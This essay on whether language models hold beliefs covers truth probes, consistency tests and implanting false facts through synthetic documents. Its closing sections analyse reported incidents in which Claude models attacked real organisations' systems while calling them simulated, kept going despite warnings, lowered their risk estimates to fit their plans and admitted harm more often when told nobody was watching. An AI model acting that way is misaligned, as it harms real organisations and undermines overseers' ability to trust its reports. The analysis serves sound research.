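The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations. If true statements tend to lie further along it than false ones, researchers call it a *truth direction*. They usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round scores 0. On the statements about cities, the probe is nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards.

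This shows that the activations carry information about whether a statement is true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) goes further and describes such a probe as able to tell whether the model *believes* a statement. That doesn't necessarily follow, because the labels came from the facts about cities, not from the model.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a state found by a probe is belief-like. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

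- *Accuracy*: the state mostly marks truths as true and falsehoods as false, on questions that we expect the model to get right.
- *Coherence*: its verdicts fit together. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and it should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read the state in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants.
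- *Use*: the state does the work of a belief in determining what the model outputs.

To illustrate use, they imagine a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state. Real cases are harder because the actions a belief leads to depend on the believer's goals. For example, an honest speaker and a liar both do better with true beliefs, but they say different things.

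Uniformity is the least convincing of the four as a condition on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, and admit that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would in some sense have beliefs. We would still say that a woman had beliefs if her brain stored geography and arithmetic differently. But without some uniformity, researchers couldn't use a probe on any subject where they didn't already know the answers.

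Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like state to be accurate because true beliefs should help explain why a model does well. They connect this requirement with charity, which applies mainly to plain matters such as whether it is raining. Similarly, they test for accuracy only on settled questions that the model has had every chance to learn about. Once researchers have found the state, they can use it to look for false beliefs on other questions. The requirement is therefore much weaker than truth-maximising charity.

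### Why not reasonableness?

Lewis's version of charity has us ascribe the errors we would have made with the same evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this suggests a different criterion, namely whether the state marks as true what the model's training and prompts support, even if it is false. They accept that this criterion may be more appealing philosophically, since developers control all of a model's evidence and could deceive it as thoroughly as Descartes's demon. They prefer accuracy for practical reasons. Accuracy is easier to test, because it's hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. They also think that successful performance comes from true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones.

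The point about testing is a good one for ordinary models. Their evidence about settled questions is mostly sound, so a reasonable model would be right about most of them, and researchers can check the facts instead of the evidence. The point about success is weaker, because we also want beliefs to explain mistakes. The model that learned from false articles about Iceland would advise a traveller to Reykjavik to pack light clothes, and the belief that Iceland is hot explains this advice very well. Researchers who labelled "Iceland is cold" as true and trained a probe on that model would be looking for a state that matched facts the model had never had access to. It would be better to label each sentence by what the articles support. Herrmann and Levinstein concede in a note that reasonableness may be the better criterion for models trained on specially chosen text.

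### Early probes and the word "not"

The best-known early truth probes date from 2022 and 2023, and each relied on a single criterion. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used accuracy. They trained small neural networks on a language model's activations for statements labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes classified new statements well. But, as Herrmann and Levinstein recount, none of the statements contained a negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method, which is about as good as guessing. This happened even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

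Collin Burns and colleagues used coherence, which doesn't require any labels. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but we do know that a coherent believer's credences in the two must add up to 1. Burns and colleagues gave a model each statement twice, once marked as true and once marked as false, and looked for a direction that gave the two versions probabilities p and q with a low value of

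(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when p and q add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe for assigning everything a probability of 0.5. So probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25.

However, 0.1 and 0.9 also score 0.01. A probe that reversed truth and falsehood throughout would score equally well, so researchers need other information to tell which end of the direction represents truth. Probes that track many properties other than truth would also score well. The sentences most Westerners believe may form a fairly coherent set, and so would the sentences that are true in an imaginary world where Paris is in Spain. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations.

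Poulis and colleagues partly explain the trouble with negation. They trained probes on positive statements about cities and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, far worse than guessing. We would expect this if those layers represented whether the city and the country go together, since Paris and Australia don't. By the middle layers, the probes worked well on negated statements too. The negation test was a serious problem for particular probes but didn't show that models fail to track truth.

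### What truth probes achieve now

Probes still have trouble with statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used examples like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on statements of this kind scored 0.82 on new ones, but a probe trained on lists of only two cities scored 0.57. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. This may be a failure of uniformity, or there may have been no belief for the probe to find. A person who reads the list of cities has no opinion about the statement until she has counted, and the model may not have finished counting by the last token.

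Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained a separate probe for each of five kinds of truth: definitional, factual, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe scored above 0.95 on new statements of its own kind and generally did well on the others. The probes did much worse on flattery. The model answered science questions, then answered them again after an invented user had mentioned her qualifications and her preferred answer. The probes scored only about 0.55 at distinguishing cases where the model switched to her answer from cases where it kept its own. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, so the different kinds of truth do have something in common inside the model.

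Ying and colleagues count the switched answers as lies. But if a user with a doctorate in mathematics says that the answer is A, that is some evidence for A, and a reasonable believer might change their mind. If the model changed its mind, the probes were correct not to classify its answer as a lie. Probes trained on the flattery examples themselves could pick out the switched answers, so something inside the model is different in those cases, but the difference could be either dishonesty or deference.

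It is even harder to tell from a model's activations whether its own answer is right. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tested three small models on their own answers to trivia questions. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to detect whether the word fitted. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting, for instance, that wrong answers tended to be longer. It scored between 0.69 and 0.76 on new questions from the same source, and between 0.57 and 0.74 on two unfamiliar question sets. These scores are better than guessing, but much too low to settle what a model believes about any one question.

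Probes may also get answers wrong because they are responding to the model's opinion instead of the facts. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on four models with up to 14 billion weights. Each model answered questions about mathematics and films eight times each. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu chose one of each, asked the model whether it believed each was correct, and kept the cases in which it judged confidently. Lu then computed a simple truth direction by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones, without using the model's judgements.

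Lu used the facts to find the direction in one subject, then tested it in the other on right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A direction that followed the facts would rank the right answers higher. In all eight tests, the wrong answers tended to rank higher, with scores between 0.567 and 0.874, so the direction followed the model's judgement where it differed from the facts.

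*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that truth probes may be detecting what a model believes, and that their readings help predict when it will take back an answer. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that standard probes also tend to classify false facts as true once developers have implanted them in a model. But *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers who train a probe on the facts may be measuring their own labelling choices rather than what the model knows.

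These results are disappointing for detecting mistakes but encouraging for studying belief. A false belief seems as true as any other to the person who holds it, so Lu's direction may have been a good guide to what the models believed for the same reason that it was a poor guide to the facts in the conflicting cases. However, Lu measures judgement only by whether the model answers "Yes" when asked, and as Lu notes, this could reflect a commitment to what the model has already written. All these models are also much smaller than the ones most people use.

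### True or widely accepted?

A test for accuracy could pick out the wrong state. Suppose researchers find two internal states in a model, but don't know that one tracks whether a sentence is true and the other tracks whether most people accept it. They first test both states on 1,000 settled statements on which truth and popular opinion agree, such as "Paris is in France". Later they try 100 statements that most people get wrong, such as "Lightning never strikes the same place twice".

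| Test | Correct: state that follows truth | Correct: state that follows opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 settled statements | 950 (95%) | 980 (98%) |
| 100 statements most people get wrong | 95 (95%) | 2 (2%) |

If they had stopped after the settled statements, they would have chosen the state that follows opinion. A few misconceptions among those statements wouldn't have changed this. If a proportion m of the statements are misconceptions, the two states do equally well when

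0.95 = 0.98(1 − m) + 0.02m,

which gives m ≈ 0.031. So the test favours the state that follows opinion unless more than about 3 per cent of the statements are misconceptions.

To find out which state the model uses, the researchers look at its advice. A user asks whether she can safely shelter under a tree that lightning has already struck, and the model answers no. The researchers switch the opinion state for the sentence about lightning. The advice stays the same, though the model now gives a different answer when asked what most people think. Then they switch the truth state, and the model recommends the tree. The truth state therefore functions as a belief, although the test on settled statements pointed to the opinion state.

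Including more misconceptions in the test would help with this model, but not with one whose advice depends on the opinion state. Such a model shares the popular misconceptions. It recommends the tree, and keeps recommending it whatever the researchers do to the truth state. A test with plenty of misconceptions would favour the truth state, which is again the wrong one, because the test scores a state on its accuracy, not on whether the model's advice depends on it.

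Herrmann and Levinstein recognise that accuracy isn't enough, because many other properties, such as being true and easy to check online, coincide with truth on the statements researchers can test with. Researchers can't avoid this problem by testing the model on Keynesian economics or string theory, because nobody can supply agreed labels for those statements. This is one reason Herrmann and Levinstein also require use. The two invented models suggest that when accuracy and use favour different states, researchers should rely on use.

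### Information and use

Chalmers makes a related distinction between two things that might determine what an internal state represents. *Information* concerns what causes the state. If a unit in a network is usually active when the input is about cats, it carries information about cats. *Use* concerns what the state causes. If increasing the unit's activity makes the system talk about cats or look for them, that is also evidence that the unit represents cats. Most theories of mental content rely on one or both. Chalmers thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas like democracy, whereas theories based on use often don't settle what a state represents.

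A belief seems to need both to carry information about the world and to guide behaviour. A damp patch that appears on a wall whenever it rains carries information about the rain, but nothing uses it. A state that made a model recommend umbrellas whatever the weather would guide its behaviour, but might be no more than a habit.

A probe by itself can mislead, because it shows only that a network's activations contain some information, not that the network uses it. For example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the board or the rules. *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* reports that they then trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But a powerful enough probe might have recovered the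 list of moves from the activations and computed the board from it, even if the network made no use of the board.

To rule this out, Li and colleagues edited the activations. They changed the state for a square from black to white, for example, and the network's predictions shifted to moves that suited the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach. The network was therefore using the states that the probes had found. Later researchers found that it also relied on many rules of thumb, so the board states don't fully explain its moves.

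Other methods start from how a model uses its internal states. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues (2022) gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continued with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations in different places to see which brought the answer back. The last layer before the output mattered most, as expected, followed by a particular middle layer. Researchers can retrain this middle layer to make a model output "Rome" instead, and the model will then advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it still doesn't continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", as we would expect it to if it had fully taken in the new belief.

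A *sparse auto-encoder* can supply evidence of both kinds. It is a network that represents a model's activations using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers at Anthropic found a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Text and pictures of the bridge activated it, and when the researchers increased its activity, the model kept talking about the bridge. This is evidence about a concept, but it doesn't show what the model took to be true of the bridge.

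| Method | Evidence of information | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | A classifier can tell from the activations whether a statement is true. | None |
| Probe with editing | The same | Changing the state changes the output. |
| Scrambling and restoring activations | Very little | Restoring certain activations restores the answer. |
| Sparse auto-encoder | Certain text or pictures activate a unit. | Increasing the unit's activity changes the output. |

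Ying and colleagues also tried editing, on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They pushed the model's activations along various truth directions while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Most of the directions that worked for only one kind of truth raised this ratio, by about 5 per cent on average. The direction that worked for every kind of truth lowered it by about 7 per cent. These effects are small and concern only factual questions, but they suggest that the state that tracks truth most uniformly may not be the one the model uses.

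Probes also detect only what researchers think to look for. Chalmers mentions work by Feng and colleagues (2024) that partly overcomes this limit. They use one probe to find people's names in the activations, another for countries, and a third to match the names to the countries. From a short description of several people, they can then recover propositions such as *Greg lives in Italy* without training a separate probe for each one.

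### Do internal methods depend on behaviour?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that a state could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria without being a belief. It might instead be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls *acceptance*, treating something as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence. What people accept guides their actions, has to be fairly coherent, and can concern any subject. But acceptance varies with the context and the stakes, whereas belief stays much the same across contexts and responds to evidence.

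Suppose a user asks a model to assume that a bridge is closed and to plan a route to the airport. The model avoids the bridge, and a probe classifies "The bridge is closed" as true. Changing the internal state that the probe detects would change the route, so the state passes the test for use, but we wouldn't conclude that the model believed the bridge was closed. Friedman and Duede think current probes are much too coarse to distinguish assuming something from believing it. To make that distinction, researchers have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes and watch what the system does.

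Friedman and Duede compare this with a debate in neuroscience. John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. They also discussed electric fish, which navigate in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers had been testing the fish with signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produces much narrower signals, and by using those they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede likewise want researchers to start with what language models do across many conversations, prompts and tools, and to look for mechanisms afterwards. They reject Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that "perfect internal access" can make up for limited behavioural evidence.

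They are right that researchers can't tell what a state does without looking at behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein's own criterion of use requires looking at behaviour, because researchers test whether a model uses a state by changing the state and seeing what the model outputs. Even the test for accuracy relies partly on behaviour, since a model's answers are much of our reason for expecting it to know where Paris is.

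The best reply is that researchers need behaviour to identify a state, but not each time they read it afterwards. Doctors connected the measles virus with the disease by studying people who had rashes, and they can now find the virus in someone whose rash hasn't appeared yet. If experiments in many settings showed which state guides a model's advice, researchers could read that state during a conversation in which the model was only flattering the user. The probe might be accurate even though the model's words were misleading. A representationalist can accept this reply as it is. An interpretationist would treat the reading as a prediction of what the model would do in other situations, but she needs such predictions too, because nobody can test the model in every situation.

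The reply works only if the new conversation is similar enough to the ones in which researchers tested the probe. This restriction matters because Ying and colleagues' probes worked on five kinds of truth but failed on flattery.

Probes could help distinguish belief from acceptance if researchers combined them with the kind of experiment Friedman and Duede recommend. While the model is planning the route, researchers could read its state for "The bridge is closed". Then, in the same conversation, the user could ask whether she should warn her sister, who crosses that bridge every morning. If the model outputs that there is no need, and its state now marks the sentence as false, the model had only accepted that the bridge was closed.

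## Evidence from consistency and action

The user finds out what the model does with "The bridge is closed" when it is no longer planning a route by asking whether to warn her sister about the bridge. On a *dispositional* account of belief, tests like this are tests of belief itself, because believing that the bridge is closed just means being disposed to behave as people who believe it typically do. Such people give the same answer however you word the question, draw conclusions from it, such as that the next bridge along will be busy, and take another route if they have to cross the river.

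No single disposition is essential to having a belief. A smuggler who believes the bridge is closed may tell the police that it's open, but he will still drive to the next one.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account of belief includes dispositions to have certain experiences, such as surprise at seeing a lorry drive across. He uses the term "belief*" for what a machine would have if it fit the rest of the pattern without feeling anything, which might be possible. This is close to Chalmers's quasi-belief. But a dispositional account makes it easy to say that something fits only part of the pattern, in which case there may be no yes-or-no answer about whether it believes.

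### Early tests of consistency

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues tested models with about 100 million weights, tiny by current standards. They trained the models to answer questions or to classify claims as true or false, then checked whether the answers were consistent with one another.

For rewordings, they compared pairs such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" The models gave the same answer to both 69.5 per cent of the time. On another set of questions, about topics such as people's awards and education, the figure was only 25.8 per cent. This is partly because some of those questions have several correct answers. The chemist Mary Good won several awards, so a model that named a different one each time would count as inconsistent even if both answers were true.

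To test inference, Hase and colleagues used pairs like "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When a model accepted the premise, it was right about the conclusion 85.6 per cent of the time. Anyone who denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models followed this rule only 16.5 per cent of the time.

The high score is less impressive than it looks. A model might accept most claims but make no connection between premises and conclusions. We could give such a model 1,000 pairs in which every premise supports accepting its conclusion.

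| | Accepts the conclusion | Rejects the conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the premise** | 715 | 120 | 835 |
| **Rejects the premise** | 141 | 24 | 165 |
| **Total** | 856 | 144 | 1,000 |

It accepts the conclusion for 715 of the 835 premises it accepts (85.6 per cent), and rejects the premise for 24 of the 144 conclusions it rejects (16.7 per cent). The real models' scores are almost exactly the same, so they give us no reason to think that those models were drawing the conclusions from the premises.

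More encouragingly, on the questions about sports teams and similar facts, the models gave the same answer to a reworded question 91.8 per cent of the time if their original answer was right, and 61.4 per cent of the time if it was wrong. We would expect this if the models had settled opinions on some questions and were guessing on the rest. It also means that an interpreter who counts only consistent answers as beliefs will tend to find true beliefs, even without a rule to look for them.

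Hase and colleagues also changed a model's answers one at a time and recorded which other answers changed. In a set of 10,444 claims, one change in twenty also changed its answers on at least 390 others. They could see no reason for most of these connections. They concluded that these models had the qualities of belief only to a limited extent, but added that a very strict standard would exclude many human beliefs.

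### Does this ascribe too much?

Hase and colleagues took their undemanding sense of "belief" from Dennett's discussion of raccoons. Dennett thought we might as well call the raccoon's state a belief, because whatever technical name we gave it, we would use it to predict the animal's behaviour just as we use beliefs.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (May 2026), DeVita objected that this goes too far. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying it wants to find the dust, and the chess computer Deep Blue's moves by saying it knows how to play. These explanations are coherent, but DeVita thinks they can be wrong about what is going on inside the machines. Words like "believe" and "want" also suggest the motives and brain states of living things. DeVita doesn't think quasi-belief solves the problem, because it only describes behaviour and so could miss rich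 internal states that are unlike anything in human psychology.

The vacuum cleaner isn't a good counterexample to interpretationism as Lederman and Mahowald define it. "It turns when it bumps into something" is just as easy to use as "it wants dust", and it also predicts that the machine will keep cleaning a spotless floor. Deep Blue is harder to dismiss, because nobody could play against it by calculating what its circuits would do. An interpretationist can answer that Deep Blue's "beliefs" predict only chess moves, whereas a person's beliefs help us predict what she will do in many kinds of situations. This answer is reasonable, but it makes belief a matter of degree, which some people will find hard to accept.

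DeVita proposes describing AI systems in neutral terms instead. His "B-state" takes a query, finds the relevant part of a store of information, and produces an output with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. A weather website that gives a 70 per cent chance of rain fits this description. The description also leaves out action. One assistant might output "This is the test copy" about a live database and leave it alone, while another outputs the same words and deletes half the records. This difference matters a great deal to the programmer, but the B-state description doesn't capture it.

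DeVita is more convincing in warning that familiar words can make us overlook unfamiliar states. If a system reliably acted on a piece of information for one minute and then ignored it, "believes" and "doesn't believe" would both be misleading.

### Giving a model a false belief

Researchers can also try to create a belief and then test for it. *Believe It or Not* reports an attempt to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible news, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Others were technical claims that sound right, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most blatant contradicted basic knowledge, like the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each false fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, and tried three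 ways of getting the model to believe it.

- *Prompting*: they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and used the best one.
- *Model editing*: they divided the description into single claims and adjusted particular weights so that, for example, "the optimal temperature for cake baking" led to 450°F instead of 350°F.
- *Training on synthetic documents*: they generated 40,000 articles, textbook pages and other documents that took the fact for granted, and trained the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

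They then tested whether the model used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it. After training it on the claim about cakes, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which is relevant because hotter ovens wear out sooner. They also tried to talk the model out of the belief. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and they had a second model argue with it over four turns.

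| Test | Prompting | Model editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it use the fact in related tasks? | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
| Does it keep to the fact under challenge? | Often not | No | Usually |
| Can a probe trained to detect implanted falsehoods do so? | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for the most plausible ones |

The documents were much less effective for the blatant falsehoods. Editing often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others unchanged, as happened when researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

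When the researchers instead trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, it answered direct questions about the fact roughly as well as before but did much worse on the indirect tasks. An interpreter who only asked direct questions such as "What temperature should I bake a cake at?" couldn't have told the two models apart.

The model that learned from varied documents is a very good case for ascribing a false belief. We should say that it is wrong about cakes, rather than make its beliefs true by taking "450°F" to mean 350°F. The code it writes would heat a real oven to 450°F, and its budget allows for the extra wear on the oven. Taking "450°F" to mean 350°F would also make its correct outputs about pizza false.

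Davidson can accept this, because he thought we can recognise a false belief against a background of true ones, and this model still knows what ovens and cakes are. The researchers found that the plausibility of a false claim to the original model predicted fairly well whether training would succeed (r² was about 0.6 on most tests, where 1 would be perfect). So a new belief seems to take hold more easily if it fits the model's other beliefs, whether or not it is true. The principle of humanity also gives the right result, since many of us would believe the claim about cakes if we had read thousands of independent-looking documents that took it for granted.

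To check whether the trained model was only playing along, the researchers told an untrained copy to pretend that the false facts were true. The copy did well on direct questions, but when they asked it to scrutinise its own reasoning, it abandoned the false facts much more readily than the trained model, which mostly kept to its answer. This makes the trained model look more like a believer than like Bratman's barrister, who accepts her client's innocence only while preparing the case.

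Its resistance to argument also slightly weakens the case for belief, because beliefs should respond to good arguments. In a further experiment on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, the researchers encouraged longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, but this made no consistent difference. In one case the model's reasoning included the usual advice of 350°F, yet its final answer was still 450°F. However, the model could draw only on its memory, which contained a great deal of false evidence. A fairer test would give it new evidence, such as the results of baking cakes at 450°F.

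The model trained on the claim about gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and even adjusted its estimate of how likely we are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to find the mistakes in a passage that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Someone could ascribe two conflicting beliefs to the model, or say that it accepts the law in some contexts. On a dispositional account, we can simply report that it fits the pattern for believing the law in one kind of task but not in another.

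### Games and long tasks

Goldstein and Levinstein found models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive, and their caution made sense. Text about chess and other well-known games is common in training data, and Othello-GPT turned out to rely partly on rules of thumb. A good move is weak evidence of a belief about the board if the player could have learned it as a habit.

Unfamiliar games are a better test. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of new games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experiment.

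A system that did well at such games would have to learn about each game and use that information to choose its moves. That would answer much of Goldstein and Levinstein's doubt about whether models can plan. We would still have to look at the moves to ascribe particular beliefs. For example, if a player tries a key in a blue door, fails, and from then on tries keys of that kind only in red doors, it probably believes that they open red doors. If the software around the model keeps track of what has happened in the game, some of these beliefs may belong to the whole system and not to the model alone.

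Games also end quickly, whereas agents now work on one task for many hours. Anthropic has described security exercises in which Claude models worked for between 10 and 34 hours, in some cases taking around 2,000 actions. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the exercise. It recognised this and tried to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work because of a mistake in the setup. It tried seven more times. Describing the model as believing that the task was impossible and wanting to stop predicts all eight attempts, and it is hard to think of another description that does so as simply.

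Long runs also show how unstable a model's apparent beliefs can be. The same exercises are the clearest evidence because they went badly wrong.

### The simulation that wasn't one

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models attacked the computer systems of real organisations. Each model was supposed to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machine. Its instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet.

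At first Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. The models regularly described them that way in their written reasoning. In September the company withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic's researchers then used four kinds of evidence. They read the models' reasoning, and they stopped the transcripts at various points and asked questions. They also edited the transcripts and reran the models from there to see what changed, and used tools that try to put a model's activations into words.

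Claude Mythos 5 was the most troubling case. In its reasoning, it described 72 per cent of the results it received as part of the simulation, and it clearly recognised signs of the real internet only three times. Yet when the researchers showed the same results to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, the copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. So the model could recognise the evidence, but rarely did so during the task.

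Its answers to questions also changed. Shortly after it had settled on a harmful plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88 per cent of reruns. By its 250th action, the figure had fallen to about 15 per cent, although the model had seen more evidence that the systems were real. When the researchers told it that nobody running the exercise would read the answer, the rate at which it admitted possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent.

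### What charity says about Mythos 5

Truth-maximising charity favours ascribing to Mythos 5 the belief that the systems were real, because they were. On this reading, the model knew what it was doing and its many remarks about a simulation were insincere. Knowledge maximisation supports the same ascription, since the model had the evidence it needed to know that the systems were real. The interpretation that makes the model's view of its situation most accurate is therefore also the least favourable to its conduct.

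Under the principle of humanity, we ask what we would have believed in the model's position. Most of us would have started out believing that everything was simulated, because the people in charge had described an exercise and the original target really was fictional. After hours of work, many of us would also have been slow to notice that we were wrong, especially if noticing meant giving up. On this reading, the model had a false belief and protected it with motivated reasoning.

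Maximising rationality doesn't settle the question. If Mythos 5 thought the systems were real, its beliefs followed the evidence, but it can't have cared much about harming people. If it thought they were simulated, it may have cared about people but reasoned badly. We can see the problem with a simple version of Lewis's decision theory. Let r be the model's credence that its targets are real, b the value it places on finishing the task, and h how bad it thinks it would be to harm real people. Carrying on is worth it if

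b > r · h, or equivalently r < b/h.

Carrying on is worthwhile if either r or h is low, so we can't tell from the attack alone which one was low. Ramsey faced the same problem in working out why someone accepts a bet.

The researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it called its answer a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent. Suppose it thought that harming people would be 30 times as bad as failing the task. Then the threshold for stopping, b/h, is about 3.3 per cent, so its original answer was a reason to stop and its revised answer was a reason to carry on. It had received no new evidence about the target in between, so it seems to have chosen a belief to suit its plan.

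### Changing the evidence

The edited transcripts are better evidence, because the researchers could change the information a model had and see whether its actions changed. They ran these tests on Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | It went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent of reruns. |
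| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | It always gave up its original approach, but in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. |
| Research model | A fictitious name in place of a real company's | It never stopped. Without the change, it stopped in 5.5 per cent of reruns. |
| Research model | A statement at the start of its reasoning that the company was real | It always stopped. |
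| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It continued in 67 per cent of reruns, compared with 69 per cent before. |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It continued in 23 per cent, mostly just reading. |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | It never continued. |

When the signs of reality were stronger, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the systems were real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead just as often. It did abandon its approach when a line in the transcript showed beyond doubt that the systems were real, which is hard to explain if it had known this all along and didn't care. This counts against the verdict of truth-maximising charity. The results are better explained if Mythos 5 had some doubt that it was in a simulation and was willing to take a large risk of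 harming people.

Another experiment suggests that even this description makes Mythos 5's state of mind sound too orderly. The researchers reminded the model that it must not touch any system outside the exercise. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. A person who believes that something is off limits doesn't usually lose the belief, or stop acting on it, after three steps. DeVita's warning about familiar words seems right in cases like this.

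Evidence from inside the model adds only a little. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these, a tool that translates activations into sentences produced text suggesting "this is real". Such tools can produce false output, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

Evidence from a separate incident makes it harder to excuse Mythos 5 by pointing to its doubts. The British government's AI Security Institute was testing the model when it tried to attack real people outside the exercise. The institute said it could not yet be certain to what extent the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". In October, its researchers reported on simulated versions of the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They found that the model often attacked even in situations where,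 if they asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. If we take those answers at face value, it believed that it would cause harm and went ahead. But its answers may have little to do with what guides its actions, and Anthropic's experiments give us some reason to suspect this.

On a dispositional account, then, Mythos 5 didn't clearly believe either that it was in a simulation or that it wasn't. It wrote as though it believed it was in one, but it recognised the contrary evidence when it saw that evidence out of context, and it usually acted the same way whichever possibility it had just mentioned. We shouldn't insist that it held one of these beliefs just because a rule of interpretation selects one.

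### Two clearer cases

The unreleased research model is easier to interpret. After losing contact with its target, it used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a sealed copy. Its reading of the evidence was biased, since it treated 31 per cent of its observations as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy of the model counted 66 per cent. But its belief affected its actions. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped attacking that company. When the researchers reran it from the point where it lost its target, with permission to abandon an impossible task, it always gave up within four turns. So we can reasonably ascribe to it the false belief that it was in a simulation. The principle of humanity explains this belief well, while truth-maximising charity gives us no good reason to ascribe it.

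Opus 4.7 had a different false belief, that it was authorised to access a real company's system. It had come across a company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and its reasoning plainly described the company's users as real. When the researchers asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89 per cent of the time. It also said 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised, apparently because it could reach the system from the exercise and the names matched. Further evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but evidence that it lacked permission changed it a lot.

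Opus 4.7 hadn't held this belief about permission very firmly. When the researchers asked who exactly had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no permission. People often give up something they have taken for granted just as fast when somebody asks about it. But until then, the belief guided what Opus 4.7 did to the company's system. A developer who assumed that it had mistaken the company for a simulation, and gave it better ways of telling real systems from fake ones, would not have changed its belief that it had permission.
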